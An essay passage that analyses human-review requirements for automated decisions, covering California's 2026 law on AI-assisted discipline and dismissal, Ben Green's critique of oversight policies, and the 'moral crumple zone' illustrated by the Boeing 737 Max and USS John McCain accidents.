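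California's law on firing applies review to a narrower set of decisions. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on a system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. The employee must also receive a written notice with contact details for someone who can give more information.

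National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads time cards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer finds in the employee's file that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output to dismiss him. Here the reviewer supplies a missing fact, the second of the five contributions, but the employer already had that fact on file. Connecting the leave records to the software would remove the need for a reviewer in similar cases.

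Human review under the Californian law is closer to error correction than to a right to a human decision. Employers may not rely solely on a system, even an accurate one, but the reviewer's task is to check the output, and she may use the same data as the system. Employees have no right to have a case reconsidered from the beginning, and a union agreement can waive the law's protections under certain conditions. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would have let workers sue for damages. In the final version, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

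National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define when an employer "primarily" relies on an automated system. An employer could therefore avoid the duty to corroborate by arguing that a manager's opinion mattered more than the system's score. But it would have to prove this in court once someone had shown that it used an automated system to make the decision.

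### When a reviewer protects the system

Rules requiring human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people often can't do the oversight such policies expect of them. He also objects, in a passage quoted by Crootof and colleagues, that the policies "legitimize" governments' use of faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. A fraud accusation looks more trustworthy when an official has confirmed it, yet 44% of the reviewed accusations in Michigan were wrong.

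Green proposes that governments shift attention from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and the public could examine both. This is a good answer to token review, but it would be slow. It suits a benefits agency better than a supplier that changes its credit model several times a year, though the supplier could follow the same principle by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

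Review can also harm the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the technology and the company behind it.

Crootof and colleagues describe two accidents that fit this pattern, though both involved operators rather than reviewers. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found that the automated flight-control system was flawed and that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its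 captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

These cases weaken the claim that a reviewer is useful because she can be held responsible for the decision. Punishing someone who could not have prevented a failure doesn't make the next one less likely, and it may distract from the cause. If the supplier gives its account manager 30 seconds for each decision and one of the customers she approved defaults, whoever set her workload should answer for the loss.
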